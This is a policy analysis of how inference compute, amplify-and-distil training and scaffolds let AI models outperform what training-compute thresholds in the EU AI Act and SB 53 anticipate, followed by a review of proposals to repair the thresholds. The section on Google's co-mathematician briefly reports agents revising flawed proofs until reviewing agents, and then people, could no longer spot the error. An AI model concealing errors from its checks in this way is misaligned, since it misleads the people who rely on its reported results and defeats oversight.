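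Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 analysis uses newer models. He wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a ban would be much weaker if extra compute during use could raise a permitted model to the level of one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, so MIRI had a stake in the result, though he writes that the views are his own.

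He matched published test results, and the number of tokens each model wrote, with Epoch's estimates of training compute. The four main tests were GPQA Diamond, AIME, a broad exam called Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with more tokens, then flattened, and on some tests fell. They flattened this way in every half-year of releases he examined.

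He also split the runs by training compute, and the models with more of it scored higher at any given number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own figures give

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300}\right) = \log_{10}(14.4) \approx 1.16$$

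A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens. He may have misread "14 times" as "1.4 orders".

The correction weakens his case. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of tokens replace one order of training compute, each order of tokens replaces 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 orders of training compute, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. At 1.16, each order of tokens replaces 0.86, so extra tokens replace more training compute than Ord assumed. Both of Ruiloba Portilla's figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks. He and Ord therefore disagree mainly about how long the exchange rate lasts, not about its size.

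Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the smaller model needs, because each of its tokens takes less compute to generate. When developers have increased training compute tenfold, they have usually used about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. If the models in the comparison follow that pattern, the smaller one generates 14 times as many tokens but uses only about 4.5 times as much compute.

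The plateaus are better evidence against Ord's example, but they have weaknesses too. Ruiloba Portilla has few data points once he splits them by training compute, tokens and date, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. His bands also mix developers and release dates, so models with more training compute may score higher partly because they are newer. He counts only single runs of each test, which leaves out repeated attempts with a check, the method with the longest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. On most of his tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew over time.

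His comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models avoids the problem of comparing models from different developers. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests models as assistants that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Extra tokens therefore seem to make up for less training mainly on easier tasks, though he estimated each model's gain per token from only two settings.

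Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful, which seems a fair reply to the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. But a much smaller jump could be enough to make the EU's threshold fail. In his data, models trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold compute match models at the threshold on graduate-level science questions when they use 14 times as many tokens.

### Who pays for the extra compute

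Using more compute per task limits how often a model can be used. Ord notes that if each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given enough extra compute per task to match a larger model could therefore have a large effect in a few places without being used as widely as an ordinary product.

Researchers disagree about whether that limit will last. Ord stresses that the cost recurs with every use. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a researcher at Epoch AI agrees that users pay heavily when a new ability first appears, but argues that the cost of reaching the same level then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.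 GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch's researcher warns that the decline might slow, because a model that is too small may never become a good general agent. The researcher also warns that tests overstate the ability of small models trained on the output of larger ones. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates show how uncertain such rates are. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, but his weighted averages were 27 or 32,000, depending on whether he left out the group of results that includes the expensive o1.

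The high cost of using models helps protect a training threshold, and this protection weakens as the cost falls. Part of the fall comes from distillation, so an ability that at first requires a large model and a lot of compute at use can later appear in a small, cheap model below the threshold.

Legislators never counted the compute spent when a model is used. This compute seems to have grown for reasons unrelated to the law. OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its reasoning model that used the most compute, so it had customers for longer reasoning regardless of the law. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for "agentic inference" grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

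A company with many customers would also use far more compute avoiding a threshold this way than it would save in training. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example, 300 million users' questions use about ten times the model's training compute in a year. Training the same model on ten times as much data would take another nine times the original training compute, once. Giving every user ten times as many tokens would take more than 90 times the original training compute every year. But someone with ten hard questions and a model downloaded from the internet would use less compute by giving each question more tokens than by training the model on more data.

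### Sixty-eight open problems on a budget

The best recent evidence of what models can do with larger budgets comes from mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test using 68 of them that Bloom considered difficult and important, all open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

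Epoch tested five models on the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. All five had the same budget, so the difference came from the models and not from the compute spent using them. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train Astra, so the result can't show whether training compute explains the difference.

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so their software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, failed attempts ran past the intended limit and cost $545 to $572. Astra solved a third problem during this accidental extension, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. With a limit of $410, Astra would have solved three problems instead of two.

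Epoch also made extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including these, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

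Repeated attempts seem to have mattered for the last two problems. At a success rate of one in three, a single attempt would usually fail, while five attempts would solve each problem with a probability of 87%. But Epoch also made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. A problem with a one-in-three chance would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time, so Astra may be able to solve a few of the 56. It can't be able to solve most of them, or some attempts would have succeeded.

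All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The $20,000 appears to count failed attempts only up to the $300 limit, and at their full cost the run would come to about $37,000. Either way, Epoch spent at least six times as much to get from two solutions to five. The $220,000 is about three quarters of what DeepSeek spent on the further training that turned its base model into R1, though Astra's prices presumably include a profit for OpenAI. Only the compute DeepSeek used counts toward a model's legal total.

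Adamczewski and Bloom stress that the extra attempts were not systematic. The test may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. A Lean version of OpenAI's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem ran to 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained such results, including how much compute they used. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the solutions came from a better model or from more compute.

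In other tests, extra compute brought steadier gains. On cyberattack tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and that some models used extra tokens better than others. It concluded that estimating cyber abilities accurately probably requires much larger token budgets than evaluators commonly assume. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that many evaluators still report results at a single, restrictive budget.

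A budget limit on a test works rather like a detection limit on a methane survey. With a $300 limit, Epoch's test records a failure on a problem that Astra can solve for $405. Regulators who use tests to catch what a compute threshold misses need to know the budget as well as the score.

### Amplify and distil

Developers can also use inference compute during training, to generate the data a model learns from. Ord thinks this could matter more than the compute used to answer customers' questions. A model that reasons for a long time, or makes many attempts and keeps the ones that pass a check, produces better work than it could on its first try. Developers can then train the next model on that work.

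AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, is a precedent for this method. According to Ord, its training repeated the same cycle.

1. Two copies of the current network played 25,000 games against each other and used search to choose each move. The search called the network thousands of times, so the play was much stronger than the network's own first guesses. This is the amplification step.
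2. Training then adjusted the network so that its first guesses came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates of who was winning came closer to the actual results. This is the distillation step.
3. The improved network replaced the old one. Searching with it produced still stronger play, from which the next network could learn.

After 36 hours the program was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against that version. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles. Distillation had turned a network that knew nothing about Go into roughly a professional-level player, with a rating of 3,055 without search. The compute spent on search during play raised its rating by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

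For a language model, a developer would let the model reason at length, train a new one to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Good play in Go is easy to recognise because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but essays and strategy don't. Ord writes that the cycle could fail if it levelled off early, needed a larger model each time or took too long per round. In October 2025 he added that no laboratory was yet known to have succeeded with it on language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

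Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of this cycle in 2026 and found only conditions that favour it. For a given amount of training compute, developers are building models with fewer parameters than the standard recipe calls for, about 40% fewer each year by his estimate. These smaller models take less compute to run, so they can generate a lot of training data. But developers also want them for serving many customers, so the trend would look the same if no one were running the cycle.

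The EU total includes compute spent generating private training data but not compute spent when a model is used, so many cycles of generating data and training on it could push a model over 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who kept training the same network, as DeepMind did, would have to count every round, while one who started a new model each time might leave out the earlier models' training.

Even a complete count might come too late. Ord points out that a developer could run many cycles in-house before putting a model on the EU market. Outsiders would then see only the last model in the series.

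## Software built around a model

A model's score can change greatly when only the software around it changes. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, and the better run cost less. A compute threshold can't capture this difference, because writing software around a finished model uses no training compute.

### The same model in two harnesses

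The games are part of ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so a model has to work them out by making moves. The test scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squaring the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons as it plays. The table shows four of these settings.

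| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences mean little, but the adapter was ahead by at least 35 points at all six settings.

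The harnesses differ in what they carry over between Astra's calls. A language model keeps nothing between calls except what the software around it passes on. The Standard harness passes on only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many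 output tokens.

Extra compute can't explain Astra's gain either, because Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses. The squared scoring could exaggerate the gap, since a model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would score only 63%. But across the 25 public and 55 semi-private games, there are 480 combinations of game and effort setting, and Astra solved only 167 of them with both harnesses. It probably failed to finish many of the rest with the Standard harness.

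ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to keep. The adapter relies on features that each provider designs for its own models, so a score with it measures the model and the provider's software together. OpenAI responds that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions its products avoid. Which score to use depends on whether one wants to compare models or to know what a customer can get out of one. ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels.

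Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

### Tools and hand-built strategies

Scaffolds often supply tools as well as memory. The model writes a request, such as a short program, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle the combat rules and the patrols. ARC Prize regards the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

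A scaffold can also contain strategies that people worked out beforehand, and these may not carry over to other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes harnesses that researchers built around three public games. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

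Scaffolds also change which problems a model solves. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed and another solved as room for better design. Part of that gap may be luck, because five runs with the same scaffold would also solve more problems together than a single run.

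### Land's 29 attempts at a puzzle

A scaffold can also choose among a model's repeated attempts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes such a system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test by ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses at the answer.

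Land, an independent researcher, built the system, which collects up to 29 answers: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts treat the puzzle as text, some as a picture and some as a program to write. If the early answers agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and each choose two answers, and a weighted vote produces the final guesses.

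In February 2026 ARC Prize announced that the system had scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 on its own scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. The closest competitor built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.0%. It was also a scaffold, made by a company called Poetiq, although Land's abstract lists it as a standalone model.

Land's system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2, so some of the gain must come from extra compute. In his data on the public puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Taking the two most common answers would have solved 120, so the judges added eight grids, or about five percentage points, for 13% of the total cost. They also missed 17 grids for which at least one candidate answer was right.

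Most of the gain came from collecting many varied answers, and the effects of software and compute on that part can't be separated without further runs. Land estimated that each run would cost about $2,400 and didn't do them. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, cost eight times as much per puzzle and scored only 1.3 points higher, so variety among the attempts probably mattered as well as their cost.

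### Google's team of agents

Some scaffolds give different jobs to several copies of a model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google built for research mathematicians, using standard commercial models without further training. A coordinating agent splits a project into parallel lines of work, each with its own coordinator, which passes jobs to agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewing agents check the results. All the agents share files, and the system keeps a record of failed approaches.

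Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, without letting Google see the questions. The system solved 23 of the 48 questions (48%), which was a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19%.

Zheng and colleagues credit the gain to the parallel work, the reviews and the tools. But the co-mathematician had no token limit, unlike models run in Epoch's standard harness, and could work on a problem for 48 hours. Its proof-writing agent could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a separate system that beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's internal test. Zheng and colleagues say their system probably cost more to run but don't say how much, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 29 points came from software and how many from compute.

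Some of the gain seems to come from the software. On a geometry problem in Google's own tests, the system turned the central question into a logic puzzle and solved it with an existing solver program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was much harder. They could also run code, but their set-up made it difficult to develop and test anything complicated.

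Other copies of a model can fail to catch its errors. Zheng and colleagues found that agents occasionally revised a flawed proof until the reviewers could no longer detect the error, which also made the error harder for people to spot.

| Case | Baseline score | Score with the fuller scaffold | Compute at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% (Standard harness) | 98.6% | About a third cheaper |
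| Land's system on ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 72.9% | About 20 times the cost |
| AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48% | Higher, amount unpublished |

Researchers can separate the two effects by giving a model the extra compute while keeping its harness fixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) makes this comparison on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. One version refines its play within a fixed harness. Others can also rewrite their memory, and some of those can rewrite their skills and tools too. Letting the harness change brought clear benefits, though ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of general progress.

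### Gains stated as training compute

If a scaffold's gain could be stated in FLOP of training, one could compare it with a legal threshold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, add an improvement such as a tool or a scaffold, and record its new score. They then estimate how much training compute, *C′*, a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the improvement:

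$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above 5. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform, on the test used to measure the gain, like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. When a technique needed further training, that training typically used less than 1% of the original compute.

Their evidence on scaffolds was much thinner. Two of the three kinds they covered had too little data for an estimate. The third, an agent called LATS, had a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming problems, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 80 times as much compute to run a model is worth 80^0.7, or about 21 times as much training compute. The extra compute alone may therefore explain the gain.

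Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a scaffold's gain is often confined to one kind of task, while more training compute helps with most. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel used the same unit to predict future gains, and they say their work contains a lot of guesswork. There seems to be no later estimate for scaffolds alone. Making one would take a series of similar models with known training compute, which the leading developers no longer publish.

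*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software problems when testers made little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made a lot. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI found consistent improvements from better scaffolding on its cyberattack tests. So a regulator's test with a simple scaffold may understate what an attacker could do with a better one.

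### Who is responsible for the system

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, and the Act calls a company that does this a downstream provider. If the company does no training, it can't become the model's provider under the one-third rule, however much its scaffold improves the results.

Under the EU AI Act, the model's developer keeps the duties for the model, including those for systemic risk if the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP. It must also give downstream providers enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. A downstream provider's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. The provider must tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If the system does something on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, the provider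 must also manage risks and arrange human oversight. A scaffold that made a model much better at hacking would not put a system on that list.

The Commission's guidelines contain one exception. If a developer has clearly ruled out the EU market for its model and another company builds it into a system sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider.

The code of practice tells developers to adapt scaffolds and tools when they test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but they have to do so before they know what other people will build. Land's system shows how hard this can be to predict, since it combines models from three companies, none of which is responsible for the combination. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety margin, with protective measures that start before a model reaches a dangerous level. In California, a company that only writes a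 scaffold has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a model.

### Whether newer models need less of it

Developers may make scaffolds less important by training their benefits into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as o1. The paper predicts that the most general ideas from today's scaffolds will follow the same route.

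*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) sums up this view as "Post-training ate the harness." It argues that a stronger model in a basic harness tends to catch up with a weaker model in a specialised one, though it calls its evidence from DeepSeek's V4 models suggestive. Land also expects the advantage of systems like his to shrink, and says that models released after he submitted his had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

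The ARC-AGI-3 scores only partly fit this argument. Astra, the newer model, did far better than Sol in the same minimal harness, so it needed less help. But the adapter still raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. Training a model to work with its own reasoning visible can make it more dependent on software that preserves that reasoning.

A model may also be unable to absorb everything its scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which a student model learned from a teacher that had a scaffold. Students of the same size as their teachers never caught up. Larger students, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The paper's explanation is a proof that a model that answers after only a little reasoning can't reproduce every search a scaffold can carry out, such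 as looking for a route through a network. The proof depends on an assumption about the power of simple circuits that most theorists accept but nobody has proved.

Compute thresholds omit the scaffolds built around a model, which companies had commercial reasons to build regardless of the law. But if a developer trains a scaffold's benefits into a model before release, that training counts toward the legal total. So does the extra pre-training if the student model has to be larger than its teacher.

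## Proposals to repair or replace the training-compute threshold

Training-compute thresholds give too little weight to reinforcement learning and do not count inference compute or scaffolding. Proposed remedies range from lowering the threshold to dropping numerical thresholds, and each would capture a different part of what the current thresholds miss.

| Proposal | Reinforcement learning | Compute at use | Scaffolds |
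|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold as a first filter, counting pre-training only | Through a safety margin | Through a safety margin | Through a safety margin |
| Use a moving line and an index of several measures | If the index includes test scores | If the tests allow enough compute | If the tests use good scaffolds |
| Add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length | Yes | Indirectly | No |
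| Limit post-training separately | Yes | No | No |
| Regulate companies that spend heavily on AI | At those companies | At those companies | At those companies |
| Classify models by what they can do | Yes | Up to the budget of the test | Only the kind used in the test |

### A filter that only starts an inquiry

Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler defend the threshold only as an initial filter. They propose that when a model exceeds it, the developer should notify the regulator and study the model more closely, and the required safeguards should depend on the results. They compare this to the EPA's ecological risk assessments, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and go further only if it does.

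They concede that compute indicates risk only indirectly. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. That is too weak to decide whether a company may release a model, but strong enough to choose which models to examine first. Compute is also cheap to measure, and cloud providers can check it without seeing a model's design. At 2024 prices, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so the duties spare most startups and universities.

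If a compute threshold used as a filter flags a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests and can relax its precautions afterwards. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model more closely. Heim and Koessler's argument depends on false alarms imposing little burden, but DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models trained with little compute raise the opposite worry, that the filter misses models it should catch.

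Their advice to count only pre-training is out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also expected any change in the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Their figures stop at July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. Under their rule, Cursor's Composer 2.5 would count as roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated pre-training compute of its base model, though its whole training took perhaps 1.9 × 10²⁵. The EU and Californian laws avoid this mistake by including later training in their totals.

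For other improvements after pre-training, Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten. In the EU that would mean a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and many more models. Even an unchanged threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The forecast may be too high, since it dates from April 2025, a few months before OpenAI made GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Regulators have a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because cheaper chips bring small companies above it.

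Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that dropping them would hurt the companies that critics of the thresholds want to protect, because regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and only the largest developers could easily afford that. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned the use of compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold.

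### Hooker's moving line and Ball's case for none

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

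A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One such model exceeded it sixfold without posing a clearly greater danger than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Hooker's leaderboard evidence, though, compares models by size rather than training compute. By the formula for dense models, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training 176 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens takes about 5.3 × 10²³. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used more training compute. Her data do show that any fixed threshold goes out of date. Heim and Koessler accept this but reply that she overlooks the threshold's limited purpose.

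Hooker would also keep thresholds, but she proposes adjusting them as the field changes, so that regulators examine the top 5–10% of each year's models. Regulators would rank models by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry them. She points out that the EU already uses a relative threshold for poverty, which it defines as an income below 60% of the median.

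A percentile threshold would make a model's regulatory status depend on how many other models are released. If developers release 1,000 models in a year, the top 5% is 50 models. If hobbyists then publish another 1,000 small ones, the top 5% becomes 100, and 50 more models come under scrutiny. Developers also cannot know before training where their models will rank at the end of the year, so regulators would lose their early warning. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, which would set the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That works only if the size of the largest run is public.

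Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to make similar recommendations to policymakers. The company may have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't affect whether the leaderboard data are accurate.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, went further in Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. His main argument is that the incentives differ from those in banking. American law applies stricter rules to bigger banks, but banks still want to grow. AI developers want to use less compute with or without a law, because it costs money, so a threshold rewards something they already do. Most of the resulting change would be drift, with a little displacement, and outsiders could hardly tell the two apart.

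Ball thinks the threshold will work badly whether regulators raise it or leave it alone. If they raise it as the largest models grow, they cover only a few companies that already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, they end up regulating much of the industry. He would rather adapt existing law and have government agencies help write voluntary standards for safety testing. Under voluntary standards, each developer would decide how much attention to give reinforcement learning, the compute used to run a model, and scaffolds.

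But Ball would allow governments to keep reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, which also need a threshold. He disagrees with Heim and Koessler mainly about whether crossing it should bring duties beyond reporting.

### Counting more of the compute

In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggests keeping the main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, for example 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy compute when they are used. This would cover the models that benefit most from extra compute, without requiring regulators to monitor anyone's use.

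Ord's rule of thumb shows how low the second line would have to be. If giving a model *M* times the usual compute is worth *M*^0.7 times as much pre-training, then

$$\text{lower threshold} = \frac{\text{main threshold}}{M^{0.7}}$$

| Extra compute at use (*M*) | Lower line for a main threshold of 10²⁶ | Lower line for a main threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
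| 10,000 times | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² |

Allowing for a factor of 10,000 in the EU would put the lower threshold below 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Extra compute keeps improving performance for longer on some tasks, such as hacking, than on others, so the right threshold depends on which danger the regulator is concerned about.

Ord concedes that his second, lower threshold would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Someone would have to decide which models had the right kind of post-training. The amount of reinforcement learning is a poor test, since Phi-4-reasoning had very little and still scored well. Because the leading developers all now make reasoning models, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one for new models.

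MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes a separate limit on post-training, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and would require approval and oversight for any run above 10²² FLOP.

The separate limit on post-training reflects the fact that some operations improve a model more than others. It caps post-training at a tenth of the compute allowed for other training, which in effect counts each post-training operation ten times. By Epoch's estimates, that weight would have been too low when reinforcement learning was new. If Ord is right that the gains available for little compute are nearly over, it may soon be too high.

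The post-training limit gives odd results when applied to known models. The run that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero took at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the agreement would not have banned it. Thomson Reuters used 1.78 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning for a model mainly for legal work, a run the agreement would have banned. MIRI could reply that R1-Zero's run was probably large enough to need approval, and that its base model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. But anyone can already download that base model.

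Another option, mentioned in Transformer's article, is to add compute at use to the total. Ord objects that the law would then regulate what people do with a model instead of the model itself. At present, a model's training total is settled before release, and the developer knows whether it has duties. If use counted, the same model could be below the threshold on a student's computer and above it in a company's data centre. The developer could not know at release which customers would push it over the threshold. With a downloaded model, the developer might never find out, and the user might not know the training total. The law would need to specify whether the developer or the user has to comply.

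Regulators could instead count the machines. The 2023 executive order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity. As Heim and Koessler note, this requirement applied to owning the hardware, whether the owner trained models or ran them. Such reports would show where large amounts of inference could take place, but they would miss Ord's thief with a few dangerous questions. In the earlier example, an answer with 10,000 times the usual compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so ten answers take 2 × 10¹⁹. An H100 chip running at 30% of its 16-bit speed could produce them in about 19 hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, a single machine with eight chips would finish in about a day.

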